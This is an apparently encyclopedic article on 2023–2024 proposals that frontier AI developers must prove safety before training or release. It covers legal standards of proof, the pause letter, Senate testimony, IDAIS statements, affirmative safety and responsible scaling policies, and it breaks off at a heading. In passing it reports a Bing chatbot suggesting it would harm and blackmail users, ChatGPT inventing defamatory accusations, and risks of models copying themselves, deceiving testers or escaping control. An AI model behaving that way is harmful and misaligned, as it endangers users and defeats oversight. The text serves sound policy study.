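# Calls by scientists to put the burden of proof on frontier AI developers, 2023–2024

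## What it means to put the burden of proof on an AI developer

In 2023 and 2024, a number of prominent computer scientists and policy scholars asked governments to require companies to show that their plans for the most capable AI systems were safe before going ahead. At the time, a company could train and release such a system unless somebody else had grounds to stop it. The demand appeared in statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists that began in October 2023, and in a few papers on what came to be known as "affirmative safety". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Science*, also argued that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans "keep risks within acceptable limits".

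The demand applies to frontier AI, meaning the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Bengio and colleagues describe these as the systems with the most hazardous and least predictable capabilities, which companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers. The researchers want regulators to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

### Two burdens under one name

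Lawyers long used "burden of proof" to mean two things, which the U.S. Supreme Court separated in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. One of the claimants in the case, a coal miner named Andrew Ondecko, wanted benefits for black lung disease. A judge had ruled for him using the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck the rule down because federal law put the burden of persuasion on the person asking for the award.

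In the AI debate, the phrase means both that the developer must produce the evidence and that it may not go ahead if the evidence is inconclusive. But a government can easily impose the first requirement without the second. For example, a law might only make companies file their test results before a release, and let them go ahead whatever the results are. Much of the disagreement over whether a given rule "puts the burden on developers" stems from this distinction.

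The burden of persuasion can decide a case, as it did in the dispute that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), over the schooling of a disabled boy in Maryland. His parents thought the public school district's plan for him was inadequate, sent him to a private school and sought compensation for the cost. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in balance, and ruled for the parents.

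The Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the parents, because whoever asks for relief ordinarily has to justify the request. By the same rule, when a company needs no permission to release a model, the burden falls on the regulator who wants to stop the release or the injured person who sues afterwards. A licensing law shifts the burden to the company without changing the rule, since the company now has to ask for permission.

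An established argument for departing from the default is that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this the parents' most plausible argument but rejected it because the law already gave parents the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation of their child. The argument also applies to AI companies, which know a great deal about their models that outsiders do not. The Court's answer applies too, because opening the models to outside examiners is another way to deal with the imbalance. Bengio and colleagues ask for both a shift in the burden of proof and outside examination, with external auditors on site from the start of a model's development.

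### One test report, two decisions

Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, such as help make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or copy itself to other machines without human help. Testers try to draw the ability out of the model and record how far they succeed.

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a new model that might be able to guide a person with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. A team of biologists spends three weeks trying to get that guidance out of it. They get fragments, some of them wrong, and nothing that would work. But they note in their report that they had no time to train the model further on biology papers, which a determined buyer might do, and that they did not connect it to laboratory software, so they cannot rule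 out a dangerous capability.

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody can show whether a model is dangerous. If the regulator can block a release only by showing that the model is dangerous, the company releases it. If the company must first show that the model is not dangerous, the regulator refuses the release on the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues reject the first rule, which they describe as "safe unless proven unsafe".

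The rules also differ in what they encourage companies to find out. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a law article, considers the simplest case, in which nobody presents any evidence and whoever carries the burden loses. A company that never looks for a dangerous capability does well if others must prove danger, at least until somebody else looks, but it cannot release anything if it must prove safety itself.

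Inconclusive results are ordinary for frontier models, so the burden of proof would often matter. In school cases, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that very few would end in an exact balance of evidence. In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues described the available evaluations of frontier models as spot-checks that could sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but could not "reliably rule them out", because a model that fails a task in the test may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further work. As an example of how fast such work can be, they note that developers quickly adapted GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to browse the web, use other software, and design and carry out chemistry experiments.

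### The standard of proof

A burden of proof comes with a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the standard sets how confident the decision-maker should be and divides the risk of error between the two sides. American courts use three main standards. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, and the parties share the risk of a wrong verdict about equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so society bears nearly all of the risk. The intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, applies in cases such as fraud or deportation, where more than money is at stake.

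How much the burden of proof matters depends on the standard of proof. Let *p* be a reviewer's confidence that a model is safe, and let *s* be the confidence required to meet that standard.

- If the developer carries the burden, the model goes out only when *p* is greater than *s*.
- If the regulator carries it, the regulator can block the model only when its confidence in danger, 1 − *p*, is greater than *s*. The model therefore goes out whenever *p* is at least 1 − *s*.

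When *s* is 0.5, the two rules disagree only at an exact tie, but when *s* is 0.95, they disagree for every *p* from 0.05 to 0.95. Courts do not work with such numbers, and the U.S. Supreme Court admitted in *Addington* that it had no direct studies of how jurors understand the three standards of proof. Still, the calculation weakens the objection that the burden of proof matters only in rare ties. It also shows that a law could move the burden to developers but change very few decisions if it set a low standard.

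A standard of proof can also be too high. In *Addington*, lawyers for a man whose mother had petitioned to commit him to a mental hospital argued for the criminal standard. The Court chose the middle level instead. It reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous, and patients who needed treatment would go without it. The science of testing AI models is also uncertain, so requiring near-certainty that a powerful model is harmless could amount to a ban, and people who want a ban should argue for one openly.

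The standard of proof is easy to confuse with a risk threshold, which is the highest probability or severity of a given harm that a regulator will accept. For example, a developer might claim that its model has less than a one in 100,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty attack this year. The threshold is one in 100,000. The standard of proof determines whether a reviewer must be almost sure that the claim is true or need only think it more likely true than not. If the standard is lax, a model that nobody understands well can be approved even when the threshold is strict.

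### Six questions

Two proposals can both say "burden of proof" and ask for very different things. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. Who must prove? Usually the developer, the company that trains the model. A firm that trains somebody else's model further, or builds a product on it, could carry a burden of its own.
2. What claim? "The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" is a claim about capability. A claim that the company's plans keep risk within limits takes in safeguards and security too, and a company might establish it for a model that does have the capability.
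3. Before which act? The candidates are training, further training and deployment. A check at deployment comes late if the danger is that somebody steals the model, or that it does harm inside the company.
4. To whom? It could be a regulator, an outside auditor or the company's own board. A judge without staff or money cannot do much with the evidence: the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release of May 2024 on the *Science* paper, put the annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute at $10 million and that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at $6.7 billion.
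5. To what standard? Many proposals would have the developer submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, but a document of that kind can be strong or weak, and somebody has to say how strong is enough.
6. What follows from failure? The regulator might refuse, delay or restrict the release, or impose a fine. If nothing follows, the developer has a duty to file papers and no burden of persuasion.

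### Drugs, and AI models in early 2023

American drug regulation has an answer to each of these. A company that wants to sell a new drug must test it and send the FDA the evidence "to prove the drug is safe and effective", according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The company must go to the agency twice, once before it tests the drug on people and again before it sells it, as *The Regulation of Drugs*, an archived official page, explains. The eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application) governs the second step. The FDA may refuse approval if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if the results "do not show" that it is safe, if there is too little information to tell, or if the company leaves out one of its studies without explanation. The agency weighs a drug's benefits against its known risks, so a drug can count as safe without being harmless. For effectiveness,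 the regulation requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies, though the agency may apply its criteria differently to drugs for life-threatening illnesses. A company that fails may ask for a hearing, but it cannot lawfully market the drug without approval. A report like the biologists' on the invented model, which found no danger but could not exclude it, would not be enough to get a drug approved.

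The same agency takes the opposite approach to dietary supplements. According to the FDA's *Dietary Supplements* (2022), companies can sell a new supplement without approval, and often without notifying the agency, which then inspects factories and monitors reports of harm.

Frontier models in early 2023 were regulated more like supplements than drugs, except that no agency was responsible for inspecting their makers. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom required a developer to get general approval before it trained or released a model. Existing law still applied to particular uses, and anyone harmed by a model could try to sue, but they would carry a claimant's usual burden of proof. Testing for dangerous capabilities was voluntary. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release, but it chose the experts and did not need anyone's permission to release the model. On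 the six questions, then, a developer did not have to satisfy anyone or meet any standard, and it decided for itself what would happen if its tests went badly. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the *Science* paper, was still complaining in the University of Oxford release a year later that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies".

Bengio and colleagues wanted the major AI companies to make detailed if-then commitments promptly and under independent scrutiny, to cover the period until regulation was ready. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a specified safety measure if a model shows a specified capability. For example, it might promise to tighten security before going further if the model can help with a biological weapon. Anthropic built its responsible scaling policy of September 2023 on promises of this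 type.

If a company promises to act only when testers *find* the capability, the burden of proof stays with whoever suspects danger. The biologists found no such capability in the invented model, so the company proceeds just as it would have without the promise. The burden moves to the developer only if the company also promises to act when its tests cannot rule the capability out.

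## The first demands in 2023 and the people who made them

### Confidence before development

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with global catastrophes, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. If the laboratories would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to make them.

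Besides the pause, the signatories wanted a lasting condition that developers build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This confidence had to be "well justified" and to increase with the size of a system's potential effects. The condition comes close to a burden of proof, because the developer has to wait when the evidence is inconclusive. But the signatories did not explain who "we" were. If the developer's own engineers decide, the condition changes little, since few people build a system they expect to do harm.

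Under the signatories' plan, laboratories and independent experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. In a footnote, the signatories claimed ample legal precedent for this standard and gave one example. It was the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That phrase sets a risk threshold rather than a standard of proof. The signatories also believed that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, so it is hard to see how a laboratory could have met the criminal standard within six months, or at all.

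The signatories could point to some industry support for a check before training. OpenAI had recently written that it might at some point be important "to get independent review before starting to train future systems". They replied that this point had come.

Fortune (2023) noticed that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. The signatories also did not say what should happen in the seventh month if the protocols were unfinished or a system failed to meet them. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute emphasised how narrow a pause it wanted. Other AI research could continue, and products already on the market could stay there.

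### The same demand from critics of present harms

Less than three weeks after the letter, the AI Now Institute made a similar demand, though its worries were quite different. The institute is a research and advocacy nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, and several of its members had recently advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Its annual report, *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), opened with four priorities. The first was to "Place the burden on companies to affirmatively demonstrate that they are not doing harm", so that the public and regulators would no longer have to find harms after they occurred.

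Kak and Myers West were concerned with harms that were already happening. Software made unfair decisions about housing, credit, health care and schooling, employers used it to watch their workers, and a few very large companies controlled the data and computing power behind it. Both women were also wary of exaggerating what the technology could do, and suggested in a footnote that "artificial intelligence" might be best understood as a marketing term.

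The AI Now Institute compared technology companies to large banks. A large bank's actions have diffuse effects on the whole economy, and although particular harms are hard to predict, everyone knows that they can be severe and that poorer communities suffer most. After several crises, the institute argued, people came to agree that financial firms should have to show that they comply with the rules and are limiting the damage. It argued that technology companies affect jobs and public information in the same diffuse way, so they should have the same duty, as makers of food and medicine already do.

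No company could meet a literal demand to prove that it does no harm, because any system that scores loan applicants will turn down some people who would have repaid. In explaining their demand, Kak and Myers West ask only that firms demonstrate that they comply with the law, which a company can often do. To check a hiring program for racial bias, for example, it can run the program on thousands of past applications and compare the results by group. Evidence about whether a future model might escape its developer's control is much harder to get.

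Kak and Myers West would accept no proof for some uses of AI, and they wanted to ban software that claims to read workers' emotions, however well it performed. They also distrusted outside audits, which the signatories of the pause letter relied on, because a policy built on audits makes people outside the company responsible for finding the harm. That is a fair objection to replacing the company's own duty with audits. But someone else still has to check the company's evidence, because the company has an obvious reason to make its product look good.

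The April report did not say when a company should have to provide its proof. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework that the AI Now Institute published in August 2023 with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said that "the burden should be on companies to prove their systems are not harmful" at each phase of a system's life. The concern was still with present harms, which a lawyer for EPIC said in Accountable Tech's announcement were "happening right now". A year later the AI Now Institute published a series on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, with a chapter on the difficulties of copying it.

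Researchers in this camp were often critics of the pause letter. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from Data & Society, another institute that studies technology's social effects, referred readers to a reply to the letter by the research group DAIR and asked for regulation to protect people's rights against the systems already in use. The two camps disagreed about which harms mattered most, but some people in each wanted companies to justify their systems first. A person can therefore support the demand without believing that AI might end human civilisation.

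### Proof before release

Senators heard more concrete versions that summer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had been pressing the issue since February, when he wrote an essay with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* began with the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. A week after its release, the chatbot was in the news for suggesting that it would harm and blackmail users. It then emerged that similar incidents had occurred months before the public launch. Microsoft had not had to explain them to a regulator, whereas a drug company would have had to.

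Marcus testified on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him, he asked for "a safety review like we use [at] the FDA prior to widespread deployment", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*. He wanted a new federal agency to carry out the review, monitor systems in use and recall faulty ones. Because the review would be required only before "widespread" deployment, a developer could make a small release without one, which is laxer than the FDA's rule for drug trials. At a later event in Seattle, covered by GeekWire, Marcus proposed such approval for any new form of AI with "considerable risks". Somebody would have to judge those risks before deciding whether the developer must prove anything.

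Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) sets out a general principle drawn from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. A product in these fields "must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria before it can be deployed or sold", and the provider has to show that it does. Russell accepted that a provider unable to show this could not deploy or sell the product.

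The principle needs criteria, but Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write the most important one, a useful test that would stop only those systems that threaten human existence. Regulators also could not require an approved design, as they can for nuclear reactors, because no design for an advanced AI system came with a reasonable guarantee of safety.

He proposed starting with basic requirements for every system, but warned that a system could meet them all and still be dangerous. A system should not copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or reveal secrets from its training data. Its provider should build in an effective way to shut down the system and all its copies. If a system broke the rules after release, the provider would have to withdraw it at once and might have to pay a fine.

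These claims are far narrower than "this system is safe", and a tester can look for counterexamples. But even the rule against defamation would have been hard to meet. Russell reported that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Training had made bad answers rarer but had not eliminated them. If providers had had to show in advance that their chatbots would never defame anyone, probably no chatbot of 2023 could have stayed on the market. Russell was willing to accept that, and expected the rules to push companies to research how to make their systems predictable.

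Russell wanted the burden of proof eventually built into computers themselves. They would run only programs known to be safe, whereas ordinary computers run any program not known to be malicious. In the most ambitious version, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the hardware would check before running it. This technique exists for conventional software, although few people use it. No such proof existed for language models, whose inner workings nobody understands.

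Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, went further in some respects. He called for "banning powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe" and for stricter scrutiny than medicines, transport or nuclear power receive, with criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems that have dangerous capabilities. For advanced systems that might develop their own goals, he suggested strict rules or a ban on development "until we have clear evidence of their safety". He also told senators that no advanced system at the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control, so his ban would have applied immediately to those systems if they counted as "powerful".

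Other items on Bengio's list were milder. He proposed requiring developers to document their safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards, so that auditors could check it. That requirement alone would impose only a burden of production, since a company could proceed even if its analysis was unconvincing. He also proposed licences for companies with access to highly capable systems, which could have allowed a regulator to stop such a company by refusing or withdrawing its licence.

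### To regulators' satisfaction

In October 2023, Bengio and Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two Chinese computer scientists at Tsinghua University. Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published the resulting statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement appeared in English and Chinese on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

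The nineteen signatories wanted governments to define red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be allowed to do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. They also wrote that developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that none of their systems would cross a red line. Developers would have to do this before deployment and, for the most advanced models, also during training.

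The Ditchley statement specified that the regulator had to be satisfied, whereas the pause letter had asked for confidence without saying whose. "Satisfaction" also implies that developers bear the burden of persuasion, since a regulator that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous is not satisfied. The English sentence could still be read as advice to developers, but the Chinese version describes a licence. It says that to obtain the regulator's approval, developers *must* prove to it that their systems will not cross the red lines.

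The signatories did not list any red lines, so it was less clear what the developer had to prove. The next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, would list them. Even without a list, the requirement was demanding. To show that a system *will not* do something, a developer has to predict how it will behave in every later use, including uses by people trying to make it misbehave. The statement warns that users could easily bypass the safety filters of the time. If the developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, the prediction also has to cover the modified copies, and no operator can shut all of them down.

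The signatories asked for evidence that would help a regulator decide. Independent auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security and the safety of its models. Developers would give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how a system would behave in outside tests and after release. Predictions are useful because a regulator can check them. For example, a developer might forecast that its model will fail nearly all of a set of virology tasks, and auditors might find that it passes a third. The model may still be harmless, but its developer does not understand it well enough for anyone to rely on the rest of the application. A run of accurate forecasts would be a reason for trust, but it could not establish how the model would behave in untested situations.

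The statement set no standard of proof beyond satisfying the regulator, so a lenient agency and a strict one could apply it very differently. It also did not cover the decision to begin training. In the announcement, Bengio and Russell both went beyond the text they had signed. Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems, and Russell added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." A developer bound by the statement could begin to train a system and satisfy the regulator along the way, whereas under Bengio's version it would have to make its case before there was a model to test, with only its plans and its experience of earlier models as evidence.

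The proposals of 2023 all put the burden on the company that develops or provides the system. They differ on almost everything else.

| Text | What the company must show | When | To whom, and to what standard | If the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Positive effects and manageable risks | Before developing powerful systems | No judge; "well justified" confidence | No answer |
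| AI Now report | That it does no harm and obeys the law | At each phase of a system's life (added in August) | No judge or standard | No answer |
| Marcus | Safety, as in an FDA review | Before widespread deployment | A new federal agency; no standard | No answer, but the agency could recall a system later |
| Russell | That the system meets specific safety criteria | Before deployment or sale | A new agency; "demonstrably" | No release; withdrawal and perhaps a fine for later breaches |
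| Bengio | That a powerful system is safe | Before training, before deployment and afterwards | Auditors and regulators; "convincingly" | A ban, with criminal penalties for dangerous systems |
| Ditchley statement | That the system will not cross red lines | Before deployment; also during training for the most advanced models | Regulators, to their satisfaction | No approval (in the Chinese version) |

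### How many scientists agreed

Many names recur in these texts. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, testified in the Senate and convened the Ditchley meeting. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed the Ditchley statement.

The later statements from the same series of meetings had more signatories, 25 in Beijing in March 2024 and 33 in Venice that September. But 10 of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley signed all three statements, and 18 of the 25 Beijing signatories signed again in Venice. In total, 47 people signed at least one. The ten who signed all three included the four conveners, as well as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the computer scientist Dawn Song, and Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, who lead organisations that ran the meetings. Bengio, Russell and Song also co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and 20 others that appeared a week before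 the Ditchley statement and later became the *Science* article. Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

Three statements from one series of meetings are much weaker evidence of wide agreement than three statements from separate groups would be. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists preventing the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction, as one purpose of the first meeting, so researchers who find such outcomes far-fetched would have had little reason to attend. The Ditchley signatories were also not all leading scientists; they included a doctoral student and a former head of the British government's Office for AI.

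*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, called the October paper a "consensus paper". TIME described the paper's recommendations more narrowly, as the consensus among AI policy researchers already concerned about extreme risks. It added that these recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. But experts who want companies to test their models before release may still disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

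The people who joined from outside the original circle are better evidence of breadth. The AI Now Institute came to its version of the demand out of concern about discrimination and corporate power. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice. All three worked for companies that would have to carry the burden of proof, so their support counts for more than an outsider's, even if signing a recommendation requires nothing of a company.

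The demand is only partly scientific. Computer scientists can say with authority that tests of a model often fail to rule out danger. Whether the developer or the public should bear the risk of that uncertainty is a political choice, however many computer scientists endorse the demand.

Bengio gave the senators an argument for caution that does not require experts to agree about the danger. He borrowed it from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off. On this view, the disagreement between sceptics and worried researchers is the reason to wait. The argument is strong when serious experts disagree after examining the evidence. It is weaker as a general rule, because a few determined critics could block any new technology by continuing to object. AI regulators also lacked the kind of established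 tests that can settle most such disputes about aircraft.

### Objections in 2023

Some well-known researchers did not sign the early letters for reasons unrelated to the burden of proof. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the robotics company Covariant, told TIME that he had found their tone too alarming. He did sign the more optimistic October paper, which proposed requiring companies to get a licence before developing exceptionally capable models, a stronger legal demand than a six-month pause.

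Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, signed none of the three statements from the International Dialogues. The signatories were people who attended the meetings, so his absence is not by itself evidence that he disagreed. He does not seem to have been absent because he thought advanced AI was far off, since Bengio told the Senate that all three now thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within a few years to a couple of decades.

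In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for a coherent reason before anyone stopped developing larger models. He remarked that many signatories of the pause letter probably agreed about little else. The letter partly supports his complaint, since the signatories' worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. A developer who wanted to show that the risks were manageable would not have known which to address. Russell's list of forbidden behaviours and the Ditchley red lines were both attempts to narrow the claim.

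Aaronson also mentioned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for many years, thought the letter did not go nearly far enough and that AI scaling had to stop entirely.

The objection most relevant to a duty to prove safety came from some developers and commentators, who warned that licences would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because only companies that build the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He was more worried that those companies would use their influence to weaken the law. His reply holds for small firms that build small models, but a small firm trying to catch up with the leaders would still face the same burden as Google, with much less money to meet it.

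Russell called the suggestion that large companies were seeking regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He pointed out that tens of thousands of cafés and restaurants open every year despite the rules they face. But a café owner can find out what the inspector will check and roughly what passing will cost. Three months earlier, Russell had told the Senate that nobody yet knew how to write an equivalent test for the most dangerous AI systems.

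## Affirmative safety: the term and the first proposals

### From a blog post to a phrase

In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash Wasil (2023), who worked on AI policy, proposed that developers provide evidence that their models were safe, and that a government body, or one approved by a government, review it. He based the proposal on the FDA. He thought it would be dangerous to let companies deploy a model just because ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, could find nothing wrong with it. By April 2023 he had heard people say that companies should be free to do this. He was glad that independent researchers looked for dangers in AI models, as they do with drugs, but he did not want a model's release to depend on whether they happened to find any.

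Wasil meant proof beyond reasonable doubt, and he admitted that nobody could yet say what evidence would provide it. Some readers of *Reframing the burden of proof* disliked the proposal for that reason. One replied that its most obvious reading was a ban on all AI development. This reader argued that a duty to prove safety makes sense when people already know that some kinds of model are safe and want developers to show that they are building one of those. Another preferred "burden of evidence", and expected that in practice a company would report that it had spent a certain amount on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and had found no problems. But Wasil had complained about this kind of evidence, in which the company itself looks for the problems.

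In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil (2023) used the phrase "affirmative safety" for their proposal in *Taking control*, a paper written for the governments about to meet at the British AI Safety Summit. Both worked for Control AI, a campaign group. A revised version from September 2025 lists only Miotti as author. They may not have been the first to apply the phrase to AI, and similar wording was already in use. In April, the AI Now Institute had asked companies to "affirmatively demonstrate" that they were doing no harm. In September, Anthropic (2023) had written about "affirmative evidence of a model's safety" in its responsible scaling policy (RSP), one of the policies that Miotti and Wasil attacked.

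### A gate below a ban

Miotti and Wasil proposed sorting AI development into three tiers by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Only a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train models above 10^24 FLOP, which they reckoned was roughly the size of ChatGPT. Between that limit and a lower "danger threshold", for which they gave no number, a company could go ahead if it convinced a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. They called this "gating critical experiments". Development below the danger threshold would continue as before.

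Companies would therefore have carried the burden of proof only in the middle band. Above the cap, the rule was a prohibition, so a company would have been refused permission even with excellent evidence. MAGIC faced an easier test, since it could build powerful systems once its own researchers and world leaders found the evidence compelling. Computation is a rough guide to danger because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, and Miotti and Wasil expected MAGIC to keep revising the cap for that reason.

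Some of the examples of evidence in *Taking control* would be much harder to produce than others. A company might show that jailbreaking its model, or tricking it past its safeguards, would cost an attacker more than $100,000, which testers could at least try to estimate. A company might also have to show that it knew every fact the model had learned, or that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative. Nobody could show either for a large language model. *Taking control* concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", and a company that could not show it would not be allowed to run the experiment. Experiments in the middle band would therefore probably have been banned as well, at least at first. The reader who had called Wasil's earlier proposal a ban had a point, although Miotti and Wasil openly argued for a ban above the cap.

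### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

Miotti and Wasil thought that responsible scaling policies had the burden of proof backwards. Under such a policy, they argued, a company may keep building larger models until auditors have clear evidence that a model is already dangerous, so the policy "presumes that Frontier AI is safe until proven otherwise". They also complained that nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, that the company did not have to say what it would do if it found a danger, and that no set of tests covered every dangerous capability. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a critique from the same period, similarly objected that developers scaled up by default and that even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions for stopping.

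Defenders of the policies answered such criticism in the same weeks. METR had done most to promote the idea, and its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the rule much as its critics did. Development would halt where testers saw dangerous capabilities and continue where they did not, provided that "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" METR considered this an advantage, because the rule could be accepted both by people who thought catastrophe was near and by those who thought it was far off. It also admitted that the science of these evaluations was very new. Some readers worried that the page would seem to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation, so METR edited it on 26 October to say that it did not intend them as one.

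Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind these policies, made more concessions. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he agreed that voluntary promises were not enough and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one. He considered the risk at the time low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for noticing when it rose. He guessed that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, and said people could fairly refuse to call a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1% risk of extinction. He and Miotti disagreed mainly about what companies should do before governments acted.

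In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, gave a better answer to the charge about the burden of proof. He distinguished two kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, and he believed testers could establish this reliably by training the model further on the task and engineering the test carefully. A safety evaluation tests whether the model *would* try, and nobody knew how to establish that reliably. A capability evaluation is enough to rule out a takeover by a weak model, whatever the model's goals. Once a model might be able to take over, the developer would have to stop scaling until it could show that it understood the model well enough to rule out deception. Hubinger wanted governments to make this compulsory.

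Hubinger's plan therefore gives the developer the burden of persuasion, but only after a capability test indicates danger. The plan depends on whether a clean test result can be trusted. Anthropic was less confident of this than Hubinger, and warned in its policy that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASL), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would test for warning signs after every fourfold increase in effective computation and every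 three months. If the tests found none, training could continue.

To that extent the charge is correct. Anthropic presumed a model safe if it showed no warning signs, even though the company knew that its testers might have missed something. But it designed the tests to trigger before there was clear evidence that a model was dangerous, with a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computation. It also counted any ability that somebody could add to a model for less than 1% of its training cost, which partly covers the buyer who trains a model further on biology papers.

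The default also changed after an alarm, when Anthropic would pause training unless it had already put the next level's security measures in place. It would resume only after adding them or confirming that the alarm was false. Before it released an ASL-3 model, leading experts would have to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. For higher levels, Anthropic expected it might need affirmative evidence of safety, which it said was generally impossible to provide at the time. It also promised to pause if it could not comply with its own rules. The text sets out these steps one by one, so the complaint that a company need not say how it would respond to danger does not apply to it.

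Miotti and Wasil had a stronger argument about who would judge safety. Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests, its own board approved changes to the policy, and no outsider could order the company to stop. Miotti and Wasil also objected that a company could set its policy aside if it feared a reckless competitor. METR did recommend a clause allowing this, provided the company openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic wrote a narrower clause for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments first.

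Hubinger had expected governments to turn the policies into law. At the start of 2025, a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* wrote that this plan looked worse than before, because Anthropic still hadn't published its ASL-4 requirements and durable regulation seemed unlikely to come in time. Anthropic kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which reached version 3.4 in 2026.

### Thresholds from the regulator, evidence from the developer

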